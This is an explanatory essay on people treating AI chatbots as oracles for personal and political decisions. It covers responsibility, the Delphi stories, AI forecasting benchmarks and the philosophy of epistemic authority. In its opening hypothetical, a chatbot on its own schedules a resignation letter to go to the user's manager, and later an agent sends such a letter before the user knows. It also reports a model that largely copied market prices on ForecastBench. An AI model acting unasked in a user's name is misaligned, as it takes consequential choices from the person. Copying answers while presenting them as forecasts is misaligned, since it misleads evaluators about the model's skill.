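# Relying on AI as an Oracle for Decisions about the Future, and Using It to Avoid Responsibility

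## What does it mean to treat AI as an oracle?

In the ancient Mediterranean, an oracle was a shrine or priest that people consulted about the future and about what to do. Writers now apply the word to artificial intelligence. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that companies train on enormous amounts of text until they can reply fluently to almost any question. People ask them whether a business will survive, whether a relationship will last, or whether to move house. Firms and governments ask similar systems their own versions of these questions.

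This kind of reliance raises one problem about knowledge (how good the answers are and when it makes sense to accept them) and another about responsibility (who has to answer for a choice once a machine has had a part in it). Either problem can occur without the other, though they are easy to confuse. A person may use a very accurate system to avoid a choice that was theirs to make, or take full responsibility for a decision based on a worthless prediction.

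### What one answer can contain

Suppose Marta keeps the accounts at a hospital, supports two children and has a job offer from a young start-up. She types all this into a chatbot and asks whether to leave her job. It replies that the start-up has about a 70 per cent chance of still trading in two years and that, on balance, she should take the offer. It also says that a resignation letter is in her drafts folder and will go to her manager on Monday at nine.

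The 70 per cent is a forecast of how likely an event is, which is best expressed as a probability. We can check it, though imperfectly. In two years we will know whether the firm exists, and anyone who has kept a few hundred such forecasts can count whether the 70-per-cent ones came true about seven times in ten.

"She should take the offer" is a recommendation. It combines forecasts with a view of what matters, and counting surviving start-ups can't test that view. Marta might reasonably go if she has a year's savings and stay if she has none, even if she accepts the same 70 per cent forecast in both cases. If she hasn't told the model how much she minds the risk, its recommendation has to rest on something else, perhaps a guess or a tendency it picked up in training. TechRadar's *Don’t ask ChatGPT 'What should I do?'* (2026) gives a small example. Its writer gave ChatGPT the price and timetable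 of an eight-week drawing class, asked what to do, and was told plainly to sign up. The reasons sounded personal, but none of them addressed the writer's budget, other plans for those evenings, or patience with being bad at something new.

A decision is the step that settles a matter, and in Marta's case the letter waiting for Monday comes close to being one. People disagree about whether a machine can really decide anything. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) avoids prejudging the question by writing "decision*" for what an AI system produces and keeping the plain word for people and institutions.

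Most replies are less clearly laid out than the one Marta received. A one-word answer like "Quit" combines a forecast with a view of what matters, and she can't inspect either one.

### Tool, adviser, oracle, delegate

Marta can do several things with the reply, and what separates them is mostly her own conduct.

If she uses the chatbot as a tool, she checks and weighs its output. She asks where the 70 per cent comes from, looks up the start-up's funding, gets a list of things she forgot to ask the new employer, and works out the answer herself. The TechRadar writer used ChatGPT this way on the second attempt, telling it not to choose and asking it for questions about priorities and constraints.

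When she treats the system as an adviser, she goes further and wants its recommendation. She defers to it to some degree, giving it special weight because she thinks the system is more reliable than she is on such questions. She still examines the grounds for the recommendation and weighs it alongside her own reasons, and she may reject it. Philosophers call a recommendation used this way a contributory reason.

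People treat a chatbot as an oracle when they let its answer settle a question without examining the reasons for it. Marta reads that she should take the offer and stops deliberating. She no longer weighs her worry about savings or her doubts about the new boss, because the answer has replaced them as her reason for deciding. Philosophers call this a preemptive reason. She still has to resign, though, and people sometimes change their minds at that point.

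Using AI as a delegate removes even that moment. Marta asks an AI agent with access to her email and calendar to compare the two posts and send whichever letter fits. She may learn what it sent in her name only when her manager does.

People mix these ways of relying on AI, even within one conversation. Marta might accept the 70 per cent figure without question because she knows nothing about start-ups, and then dispute every part of the recommendation.

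These definitions leave open whether oracle-style trust is ever justified. People reasonably trust a pocket calculator without redoing the long division. We need evidence and argument to decide whether any question about the future is enough like long division to justify the same trust, and the answer may well be different for tomorrow's rain than for somebody's marriage. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) uses the word more narrowly, to mean an all-knowing authority on subjective personal questions, and starts from the worry that people rely on it too much. The paper sorts this reliance by what the user hands over, from beliefs and value judgements to decisions and actions. In Marta's case, the 70 per cent falls roughly at the start of that range and Monday's letter at the end.

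Writers on AI safety also use "oracle" to mean a system designed only to answer questions. In *Oracle AI*, Pablo traces this proposal to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Here the word means a kind of trust that a person can place in an AI system or withhold from it, whatever its design.

### Croesus and the wooden wall

At Delphi, a Greek shrine, a priestess spoke for the god Apollo. Two stories in Herodotus's *Histories* (Godley's translation, 1920) show how differently people can treat the same oracle.

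Croesus, king of Lydia in the sixth century BC, was considering war with Persia. He had some grounds for trusting the oracle at Delphi. According to the introduction to *Croesus, Prophecy, Misfortune*, he had earlier sent test questions to several oracles, and only Delphi answered correctly. When he asked about the war, he received a forecast and a recommendation. If he sent an army against the Persians, he would destroy a great empire, and he should find out which Greeks were the mightiest and make them his friends. Croesus assumed that the empire was that of Cyrus, the Persian king, and sent two gold coins to every man in Delphi. He then asked whether his own reign would last. The priestess answered that he should flee when the Medes had a mule for their king. This pleased him most of all, because he thought a mule would never be king.

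Croesus went to war and lost his kingdom. Herodotus writes that when Croesus complained, the priestess replied that he should have sent again to ask whose empire the god meant. The mule in the prophecy was Cyrus, the son of a Median mother and a Persian father of lower standing. Croesus accepted that the fault was his own.

Croesus did a lot right. He tested his source and even asked a follow-up question, and the forecast came true. But he treated his own victory as settled when the forecast didn't include it. Arieti, a modern commentator, thinks it is too harsh to call him naive. A king who hears that he will destroy a great empire and should look for allies can hardly expect anything but victory, since the advice about allies would make little sense if he were going to lose. That seems right about the wording, but Croesus badly wanted to read it that way, and sending another messenger to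 Delphi would have taken very little effort compared with fighting a war.

In 480 BC, with a Persian invasion approaching, the Athenians consulted the oracle at Delphi, which offered hope that a "wooden wall" would stand. Their envoys wrote down the answer and took it home to the people, who argued about what it meant. According to Herodotus, some of the older men thought the wall was the Acropolis, the citadel, which a thorn hedge had once surrounded. Others thought it was the fleet. But in the final verses the oracle said that the island of Salamis would bring death to "women's sons", and the professional interpreters concluded that Athens would lose a battle there.

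The professional readers of oracles advised the Athenians not to resist, but to leave Attica and settle somewhere else. Themistocles, a politician who had recently risen to prominence, disagreed with them about one adjective. The verse called Salamis "divine", and he argued that the god would have called it "cruel" if Athenians were meant to die there. He concluded that the dead would be the enemy's and that Athens should get its ships ready. Herodotus writes that the Athenians judged Themistocles the better counsellor. They fought at Salamis and won. A few people who kept to the literal reading barricaded the Acropolis with doors and planks, and the Persians besieged them there.

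The Athenians trusted the oracle's forecast but kept the decision open. They debated rival readings of it in public, and followed a man whom they could question, and could blame afterwards if he turned out to be wrong. Nobody in the debate doubted that the answer was true, so calling them sceptics would be too generous. An argument from one adjective was also weak grounds for fighting a naval battle, and their victory doesn't prove that they reasoned well.

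The obscurity of Delphi's answers helped the Athenians in a way, because people have to discuss an answer that nobody understands. Cheng and colleagues contrast this with language models, which are available at any hour and cut short the work of interpretation. The reply Marta received gives a firm, a figure and a time on Monday. It leaves her much less to interpret than the Athenians had, though the figure may deserve just as much thought.

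### The drunken captain

The priestess held Croesus responsible for his own defeat. This could mean different things because "responsible" has several senses. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated them with an invented sea captain, in a passage Karin Boxer quotes in her chapter of Pulman's *Hart on Responsibility*. As captain, the man was responsible for the safety of his passengers and crew. On his last voyage he got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship with everyone else aboard. There were rumours that he was insane, but the doctors considered him responsible for his actions. He always maintained that the winter storms were responsible, but the courts held him legally responsible. Hart adds that he is morally responsible for many deaths.

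The captain's duty to his passengers is a role-responsibility, a duty that goes with a position. Hart counts even quite informal positions. If two friends on a mountaineering trip agree that one will look after the food and the other the maps, each has a role. Boxer would extend the idea to give every normal adult a standing role-responsibility for her own actions. On that view, Marta has a role-responsibility for her choice of job even though nobody appointed her to it, and this is separate from her duties to her children.

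Something is causally responsible for an outcome if it helped bring it about. This can be true of a storm or a chatbot's reply as well as a captain. Porter and colleagues require only that a cause be a necessary element in some set of conditions that together suffice for the result. If Marta would have stayed at the hospital without the reply, the reply was a cause of her leaving, and so was Marta herself. One cause doesn't cancel another, so the captain's appeal to the weather also fails.

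The doctors certified capacity-responsibility, the ability to understand and control what one is doing. Lacey (2015) argues in *Responsibility without consciousness* that the core idea in Hart's thinking is that people answer for their actions only if they can understand the relevant considerations and control their behaviour. Marta doesn't lose either ability by using a chatbot. Porter and colleagues hold that an AI system can have tasks and cause things but can't bear moral or legal responsibility, because it can't choose to act differently. They describe this as the dominant view among philosophers and build it into their framework as an assumption.

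Someone who has the capacity to make a choice and makes it is usually answerable for it, meaning that others can justifiably demand her reasons. If Marta's sister asks why she resigned, "I was exhausted that week" explains the resignation but doesn't give a reason in this sense, because it leaves out what she saw in the idea. "I asked a chatbot" sounds like the same kind of explanation by itself. It becomes a reason if Marta can say why she trusted the system on this particular question, perhaps because she had seen its forecasts about small firms come true. When she trusts the chatbot as an oracle, she therefore has to justify her choice of source rather than her choice of job, and she may have a good justification. But she can't present the resignation as something the software produced and she merely witnessed, which philosophers call agency laundering.

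Being answerable is also different from being to blame. According to Porter and colleagues, it is reasonable to ask a person for her reasons if she helped to cause the outcome, could have chosen otherwise and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. Blame also requires a failure to meet a duty or a standard of care towards others. If things go wrong, Marta's best excuse is that she could not reasonably have foreseen it, because a confident forecast from a source with a good record may have hidden a danger that nobody in her position would have spotted.

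Role-responsibility concerns what someone ought to do in the future, while blame concerns what has already happened. Lagnado and Gerstenberg, who study how people judge responsibility, call role-responsibility prospective and causal responsibility retrospective. Before Monday at nine, Marta's duties include reading the new contract, finding out how many months of cash the start-up has, and asking what the 70 per cent is based on. If she does all of this and the firm still collapses, she may have much to regret, but she isn't to blame. If she checks nothing and prospers, she has still gambled with the rent money her children depend on. The priestess applied both ideas to Croesus when she said that he ought to have asked whose empire it was and, since he hadn't, should blame himself.

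### Who is asking now

At an event held by the investment firm Sequoia Capital in May 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said of young users that "they don't really make life decisions without asking ChatGPT what they should do" (Fortune, 2025). He went on to say that ChatGPT has "the full context on every person in their life" (Quartz). Altman gave no numbers and has a commercial interest in the claim being true, so his remark is best taken as an informed impression.

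Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) took a random sample of a million conversations from March and April 2026 and narrowed it to about 639,000 from distinct users. In roughly 6 per cent of those, or about 38,000, people asked what they should do in their own lives. Of these, 26 per cent concerned work and careers, which makes close to ten thousand people in a position like Marta's. Claude's users aren't a cross-section of the public, and an automated classifier sorted the conversations.

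Broader surveys don't clearly separate the categories. The Czech news site iDNES.cz reports that in May 2026 polling, researchers at Elon University and the *Washington Post* found that nearly a third of Americans take personal, emotional or social questions to chatbots, though this includes people looking for entertainment. TechRadar cites a survey of 2,000 adults in which 46 per cent had let AI make a difficult decision for them. The company behind the survey, Headway, sells a learning app and coined the word "decisionrot", which is reason to treat the figure with some caution.

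Cheng and colleagues provide the most evidence on the trend. In 68,000 prompts from two public collections, they found that oracle-like use rose between 2023 and 2026 and was more common among younger users. They saw a similar pattern in 140,000 prompts from chat histories donated by 52 volunteers, many of whom hadn't realised that they used AI this way and were unhappy to find out. Fifty-two people is a small sample, but a harder problem to fix is that prompts record only what people asked, not what they did with the answers. "Should I quit my job?" could come from someone who wants an oracle or from someone who wants an adviser and will question the advice. Anthropic acknowledges a similar limit in its transcripts, which don't show whether Claude changed anyone's mind.

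Officials also consult AI. In an interview that the newspaper *Dagens industri* published on 3 August 2025, Ulf Kristersson, then Sweden's prime minister, said that he used AI tools quite often, if only for a second opinion. *AI in government?* (Thanh Danh, 2025) quotes examples of what he asked: "What have others done? And should we think the complete opposite?" Those are rather good questions for a tool or an adviser. Two days later, The Guardian's *We didn’t vote for ChatGPT* (2025) reported criticism from technology experts and from a Swedish newspaper that accused him of falling for "the oligarchs' AI psychosis". The complaint in the headline would be valid even if every suggestion had been excellent, because voters can demand reasons from a prime minister and remove him, but can't do either to a chatbot. By his own account, Kristersson made the final decisions, though only he could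 say how much the second opinion influenced him.

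## How well does AI predict the future?

How much weight Marta should give her 70 per cent, or Kristersson his second opinions, depends partly on how often such answers are right. Researchers can measure this for forecasts by asking people and AI systems how likely future events are, then scoring their probabilities once the outcomes are known.

### Scoring a probability

The usual measure is the Brier score. If p is the probability that the forecaster gave and o is the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), the score is

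(p − o)²

and lower is better. A forecast of 80 per cent scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Anyone who answers 50 per cent to everything scores 0.25 every time.

Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to be honest. Suppose someone believes that an event has an 80 per cent chance of happening. If she says so, her expected score is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. If she exaggerates to 100 per cent to sound impressive, or retreats to 60 per cent to be safe, her expected score rises to 0.20, which is worse.

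Marta's 70 per cent forecast will score either 0.09 or 0.49, but she can't judge whether it was a good forecast without looking at many others. She can check their calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen, but good calibration is easier to achieve than it sounds. Suppose seventy out of a hundred start-ups will survive for two years. One forecaster knows only this overall rate, called the base rate, and gives every firm a 70 per cent chance. He is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.21 on average. A second forecaster reads the firms' accounts. She gives fifty firms a 90 per cent chance, and forty-five of them survive. She gives the other fifty a 50 per cent chance, and twenty-five survive. She is also perfectly calibrated, but she has a better average score of 0.17, and only her forecasts would help Marta tell a sound firm from a shaky one.

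Someone who thought that start-ups hardly ever fail might still learn something from the first forecaster's number, but it is useless for choosing between firms. A chatbot with no information about this particular start-up may well have arrived at its 70 per cent in the same way.

### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench is the best-known comparison between AI and top human forecasters. The humans are superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters distinguished events that would happen from those that wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as regular forecasters did 60 days ahead.

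Each round has 500 questions, according to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's published data. Half are "dataset questions", which software generates from templates and series of figures such as share prices. The other half are "market questions", which come from sites where people bet on or forecast events. Nobody knows the answers when the forecasts are due. Because entrants have answered different questions, the institute adjusts their scores for difficulty. It then converts them to a Brier Index, 100 × (1 − √Brier), on which someone who always says 50 per cent gets 50 and a perfect forecaster gets 100.

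In October 2025, the best model in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* had a Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). The institute extended the trend in a straight line and projected that AI would catch up in late 2026. By July 2026, its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, and combines forecasts from several models. It also ranked above the median superforecaster on market questions, where it scored 76.6 on 11 August against the median superforecaster's 75.6.

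"Statistically indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal". The institute gives a p-value of 0.41 for Cassi's system, which means that if the two sides were equally accurate, luck alone would produce a gap at least this large, in the same direction, about four times in ten. This is not good evidence of a difference, but a small real difference could easily go undetected.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the institute compared steadily improving machines with human forecasts from 2024. Thirty-nine superforecasters gave their answers once, on 21 July of that year, and only 57 of their market questions have resolved. They worked largely alone, although research has found that teams do better. The company also complains that some of the market questions, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo,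 are nothing like the unfamiliar crises its clients ask about. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in making these criticisms, but it is right about the 2024 comparison, which the institute lists among its own caveats. The institute planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

The age of the human data also makes the published scores easy to misread. The superforecasters' market score fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although none of their forecasts changed. Dominus explains that the index depends on how hard the whole pool of questions has been, and that the pool had become harder. Cassi's August score is therefore not directly comparable with the superforecasters' April score, because the two are on different scales.

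Scores on the market questions may partly reflect copying. Entrants on the main leaderboard can see the betting or forecasting site's probability from ten days before their answers are due. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* quotes the institute's finding that GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, had largely copied these figures. The model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with them, and it submitted the exact number on 26 of 122 questions.

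Dominus calculated that an entrant who always did this would score about 70.9, and that 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard scored no better. The institute's baseline models scored 51.5 on market questions without the price, which is close to guessing, and 68.1 with it. Most of the skill in a typical entry therefore seems to come from the people who set the price. The superforecasters, who also saw the price, and Cassi's system have the best case for having improved on it, but the evidence is weak even for them. Among 527 entrants, a couple could come out slightly ahead of the market by chance, and none led by enough to rule that out.

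### The Metaculus tournaments

In its reply, Good Judgment also cited the forecasting site Metaculus, where professional forecasters had been beating AI by what it called a large margin, but that margin has almost disappeared.

Metaculus (2026) runs a series, FutureEval, in which people and AI systems answer the same new questions. In the spring 2026 season, 173 bots (programs that developers build around language models) forecast on 297 scored questions. Ten "Pros", forecasters whom Metaculus picks for their records, answered 99 of these. The Pros had three days for each question. The bots had the last hour and a half of that time and couldn't see the Pros' answers. Metaculus then compared the Pros' combined forecast with that of the ten bots that had done best on the questions the Pros didn't answer.

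When an event happens, the bots score 100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ Pros' probability), so zero is a draw and a negative score means that the Pros did better. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots averaged −20.03, which is about what they would get for giving 66 per cent to an event that happened when the Pros had given it 81 per cent. In spring 2026 they averaged −1.25, which is like giving 80 per cent when the Pros gave 81. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a summer score of −0.26. Neither the spring nor the summer gap is statistically significant. In February, Metaculus had projected that AI could surpass its Pros by mid-2027, which now looks cautious, if anything.

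Individual bots do worse than a hand-picked team. In spring, nine of the ten Pros beat every individual bot, and in summer four did. Combining the forecasts of all 274 summer bots gave a score of −12.08, far worse than the best ten. So "AI" in these results means a small number of carefully built systems. The developer of the spring winner says that it runs several kinds of web research at once, gives the results to language models, and combines repeated forecasts. Metaculus's own bots, the best of which finished eighteenth, are much simpler. Each one searches the news and then gives a model a single prompt with instructions to consider how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and how each answer could come about. The bot does this five times and combines the results.

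The AI Marta is using probably forecasts more like the simple bots than the specialised systems, or worse than the simple bots if it doesn't search. The difference may not last. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind the specialised systems.

AI has also begun to win forecasting contests designed for people. The Hindustan Times reports that on 5 September 2026, AI systems took first, second and fifth place among hundreds of entrants in the seasonal Metaculus Cup. No AI had won before, and the best one in the spring Cup had come third. Jeffrey Liang estimates that he built the winning bot in less than 150 hours, with a couple of thousand dollars' worth of computing and data. It beat the entries of four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

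The Cup is weaker evidence than FutureEval, because anyone can enter and the entrants aren't necessarily the best forecasters. They also earn more points the longer their forecasts stay close to the truth, which probably favors a program that can check the news all night. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, whose writer works with one of the AI start-ups, compares such results to exhibition matches. Winnings from betting deserve even more caution, because with enough gamblers, somebody will make a huge return by luck. One developer turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market, which was the sixth-best return in the site's history.

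Still, by late 2026, the best AI forecasting systems were about as good as very good human forecasters at answering questions that resolve within a few months. The ForecastBench and Metaculus results both support this, and Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* found that a few top human forecasters had lost confidence that they could beat AI.

### How a test can flatter a forecaster

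Earlier claims about AI's forecasting ability rested on weaker evidence. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warn in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that information from after the forecast date can leak into tests of this ability, and that good test results may not carry over to real-world forecasting.

When researchers test a model on past events to avoid waiting for outcomes, the answers can leak. If someone asks a model in 2026 to "forecast" a 2025 election, the result may be in its training data. Even if that data stops before the election, a web search can return an old article that someone has since updated with the result. ForecastBench and FutureEval avoid this by using only questions about future events. Developers often can't wait that long, so they test their systems on snapshots of old data. This lets them repeat a question as often as they like, but the scores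 are only as trustworthy as the snapshot.

Forecasters' scores also depend on which questions they are asked. Half of ForecastBench's market questions came with a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100, so their outcomes already seemed nearly certain. Two forecasters who both answer 2 per cent to such a question will look equally skilled, even if one understands it and the other has copied the number. In the spring FutureEval season, the answer to 67 per cent of the yes-or-no questions was No. Someone who answered 33 per cent to all of them would have been perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of about 0.22, without reading any of them. Metaculus partly avoids this problem by comparing forecasters on the same questions, so nobody gains much from an easy question that everyone gets right.

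Selecting questions by when they resolve can distort scores more. Suppose that in 2026 a researcher collects questions of the form "Will this happen before 2035?" and scores the ones that already have an answer. Those questions can have an answer only if the event has happened or has become impossible. If most of the early answers are Yes, a forecaster who says Yes to everything will score well. Good benchmarks avoid the crude version of this mistake, but they still can't score questions that haven't resolved. ForecastBench includes questions that run for up to ten years, and Good Judgment notes that the ones resolved so far are mostly the short ones.

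### Distant and rare events

A good record on short-term questions is weak evidence of skill on long-term ones, partly because they call for different habits. Most things stay the same from one month to the next, and Metaculus reminds its own bots in their prompt that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo. Over twenty years, that habit could be a serious handicap. There may also be limits no forecaster can get past. Weather forecasts become random about 15 days ahead because the atmosphere is chaotic, and nobody knows the equivalent limit for politics or the economy.

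Direct evidence on long-range forecasts is scarce even for people, because researchers don't want to wait decades for a result. The one study of 25-year forecasts that Astral Codex Ten mentions covers only human forecasters. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, thinks human judgement still has an edge over AI when forecasting years ahead, but competent AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to check whether he is right.

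A forecaster with a strong overall record can also be consistently wrong about one field. The Forecasting Research Institute reviewed 38 near-term questions from a tournament on long-term risks, all of which had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate, and both groups beat educated members of the public. But both underestimated progress in AI and overestimated improvements in climate technology. According to Astral Codex Ten, AI forecasters have continued to underestimate AI. Some experts regard this as one large error that affects many related questions, and expect it to even out. Others suspect that historical base rates are a bad guide to this technology. Either way, a good average across elections and oil prices offers little reassurance about the accuracy of forecasts about AI.

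More basically, forecasts of rare events are hard to check because there are so few events to check them against. Suppose one forecaster says that each of a hundred hospitals has a 1 per cent chance of a serious fire this year, and another says 3 per cent. The first expects one fire and the second three. If two hospitals burn, the result hardly favours either forecast. Even if the true risk is 3 per cent, there is roughly a one-in-five chance of seeing no more than one fire, which would make the 1 per cent forecast look right. This calculation assumes that the fires are independent. If one faulty brand of wiring could cause several of them, the hundred hospitals provide much less evidence than a hundred independent cases would.

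The Brier score doesn't help much with rare events. If the true risk of a fire at a hospital is 3 per cent, a forecaster who says 3 per cent can expect a score of about 0.0291, and one who says 1 per cent can expect about 0.0295. On a leaderboard they would be practically tied, but an insurer that based its premiums on the 1 per cent forecast would collect only a third of what it needed to cover claims. Across a thousand hospitals, the first forecaster would expect thirty fires and the second ten, so the actual number would usually show which forecast was better. For a risk of one in ten thousand, or a disaster that could happen only once, nobody will ever have enough cases to make that comparison.

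Marta wants to know whether the start-up will survive, but also how her life will go if she takes the job and how it will go if she stays. The last two are conditional forecasts. Astral Codex Ten reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI models on conditional forecasts, about a year before the report, they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. The researchers were preparing a new test and hadn't yet determined how good the current systems were.

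Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead Marta about causes. People who join start-ups might earn more five years later because they were more ambitious to begin with, in which case the job itself would do nothing for her income. The institute is using Freeciv, a computer strategy game, to test whether AI can tell causes from correlations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing, and see what happens. They can't do that with Marta's life, though a game is much simpler than a career.

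### Single lives

The best-known test of how well data can predict individual lives is the Fragile Families Challenge, which Salganik and colleagues describe in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020). It used data from a long-running study of about 5,000 children born in large American cities between 1998 and 2000, most of them to unmarried parents. Interviewers spoke to the families at the birth and when the child was one, three, five, nine and 15, according to *Psychological Predictors of Sexual Intimate Partner Violence against Black and Hispanic Women*, which used the same interviews.

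The organisers gave 160 teams the data from birth to age nine, almost 13,000 variables for each family, and the age-15 results for some of the families to train their models. The teams then had to predict six outcomes for the rest, including the child's school grades and whether the family had faced eviction. The best models explained about a fifth of the variation between families in grades and material hardship, and only about a twentieth in the other four outcomes. The best models barely improved on a simple model that used four variables.

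In *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024), Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families to find out why. They concluded that people should expect many life outcomes to be unpredictable, even with complex algorithms and large datasets.

The Challenge took place before today's language models existed, so a current system might do somewhat better. It would still have to predict from written information, and much of what changes a life is never recorded or hasn't happened yet. Marta's chatbot has only a paragraph or two about her, far less than the teams had about each family. Its one advantage is that she can tell it things no survey asked about, such as why she is tired of the hospital, but nobody seems to have shown that this makes up for the information it lacks.

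### Where a track record can exist

AI forecasters can now build long public records on subjects that produce many questions that resolve within months, such as interest rates, elections, company results and petrol prices. Users can check a system's record before relying on it for such questions. The record needs to cover that same system and the same kind of question, because success at predicting petrol prices is poor evidence that a system can predict wars.

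Marta's question about the start-up could eventually join this group. There are plenty of start-ups, but nobody can score today's two-year forecasts about them until late 2028. By then the developers will probably have replaced the model several times, and the record will be for one that nobody uses any more. All long-range forecasts have this problem while the technology is changing so quickly.

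For some questions, no track record can exist before the decision has to be made. For example, if the question is whether a new weapon will start a war in the next thirty years, the answer will come too late, and there is no large set of similar cases to learn from. A user can then judge the forecast only by its reasoning and by the system's results on other questions, which may not be very similar. It is even harder to judge a forecast of whether Marta would have been happier at the hospital, because if she leaves, no one will ever learn the answer and the forecast can't be scored.

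## When is it rational to put an AI's judgement in place of one's own?

Marta can see from a system's good forecasting record how often it is right, but she still has to decide what to do with her own opinion once it has answered. She could drop her opinion or adjust it partway toward the system's answer. Philosophers were debating this choice long before chatbots, mostly in relation to doctors, governments and churches.

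### Authority as a service

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz asked what could justify doing what someone else tells you. He called his answer the service conception of authority, and defended it again in *The Problem of Authority*. Its core is the "normal justification thesis" from his book *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Roughly, someone has authority over you if you will probably act better on the reasons you already have by following her directives than by working from them yourself. For example, a man who is bad with money already has reasons to prefer some investments to others. If he would serve those reasons better by doing what his adviser says, she has authority over him about investments.

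A directive from a real authority is a preemptive reason, which means it replaces a person's own reasons on the question. Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, gives the example of a driver at a red light. He may be in a hurry and he may worry about a fine, but if he accepts the law's authority, he stops because the light is red. He is still aware of the other considerations but doesn't weigh them against each other.

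One objection to Raz is that his account of authority only explains good advice. Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, argues that doing better by obeying someone is the wrong kind of reason for thinking that they have authority over you. If Marta would do better by following everything a chatbot says, she would be wise to listen to it, but it doesn't follow that she owes it obedience.

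The philosopher Linda Zagzebski extended Raz's account from action to belief. On her view, I am justified in taking someone's belief as authoritative if I conscientiously judge that I am more likely to reach the truth and avoid error by believing what they believe than by working it out myself. I should then let their belief replace my other reasons. Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, applies this to machines too, saying that even a GPS system can be authoritative in this way, and the review of her book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews adds thermometers.

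Authority over belief does differ from authority over action in one important way. A government can create a reason to drive on the left by passing a law. Keren points out in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief* that an expert cannot create a good reason to believe something in this way. An expert can only pass on reasons she already has, and if she has none, her word is misleading. If Marta's chatbot more or less guessed its 70 per cent, Marta has only a guess, however firmly the chatbot stated it.

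### The track-record argument

The best-known argument for letting an authority's judgement completely replace one's own is about accuracy. Raz imagines deciding whether to sell some shares, with advice from an expert about whom he knows only that she is right more often than he is. On this argument, he should simply follow her advice. If he made up his own mind first and then gave her view some extra weight, he would still sometimes disagree with her, and would then be acting on the less reliable judgement.

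Sometimes overriding an AI that is more accurate than you can lead to many more mistakes than always following it. Suppose, in an invented example, that an AI gets 90 out of 100 yes-or-no questions right and Marta, working alone, gets 70, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will agree on 66 questions and disagree on 34. Where they disagree, the AI will be right 27 times and Marta 7 times. If she keeps her own answer in half of the disagreements, and is no better than chance at choosing which half, she will get about 80 questions right, compared with 70 if she ignored the AI and 90 if she always copied it.

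People seem to find this policy difficult. Zagzebski cites experiments, which Lackey describes, in which rats and humans predict whether a red or a green light will flash next. Green comes up 75 per cent of the time. Rats choose green every time and are right 75 per cent of the time. Humans keep trying to pick out the reds, so they choose green about 75 per cent of the time and are right only about 62 per cent of the time.

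Weighing can also go wrong because people have to use their own judgement to do it. Lackey describes someone who knows she is bad at recognising sexist remarks and that her colleague is good at it. If she treats the colleague's verdict as one more piece of evidence, she will assess it with the same faulty beliefs that made her unreliable. Lackey also quotes Paulina Sliwa, who thinks moral advice is useful partly because it ends reflection before people can talk themselves out of following it. Croesus wanted his war, and would have done better to let somebody else interpret the oracle. Marta is tired of the hospital and would love to hear that the start-up is safe, which could bias her weighing too.

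Grundmann's argument in *Preemptive Authority* doesn't depend on counting past successes. In his example, a pupil named Sara learns from her teacher that Einstein rejected the idea that two events are always either simultaneous or not. Her everyday experience suggests that Einstein was wrong, but he had everyday experience too and was far better at working out what it showed. If Sara moves even slightly away from his conclusion because of her own experience, she either counts the same evidence twice or weighs it worse than he did, so she should give her experience no weight.

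Grundmann compares this to learning that a red lamp is shining on some objects that look red. Once you know about the lamp, their red appearance is no longer evidence of their colour, and looking again or harder won't help.

These are strong arguments. If Marta knows that a system is more accurate than she is on a certain kind of question, and that its answer already takes into account everything she knows, a feeling that the answer is wrong is not a good enough reason to depart from it.

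### What the argument leaves out

Raz has to either sell the shares or keep them, and putting off the decision amounts to keeping them. Keren objects that beliefs are different, because a person can also suspend judgement. In the invented example, Marta could believe the AI only when it agreed with her. Out of 100 questions, she would then hold beliefs on 66 and be wrong about 3 of them, an error rate of under 5 per cent. If she copied the AI, she would be wrong about 10 of the 100. So if she mainly wants to avoid false beliefs, her own less reliable opinion is worth keeping as a check.

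Zagzebski replies that the authority can suspend judgement too, and that Marta should do so when the authority does. She grants that the right policy also depends on how much a person hates falsehood compared with how much she loves truth. In the example, caution would leave Marta with 27 fewer true beliefs and 7 fewer false ones, so it would be worthwhile only if a false belief were nearly four times as bad as a true one is good. Weighing false beliefs that heavily might be sensible for a historian who can leave a question open for years. Marta can suspend judgement about the start-up indefinitely, but if she hasn't resigned by the offer's deadline, she has in effect stayed at the hospital.

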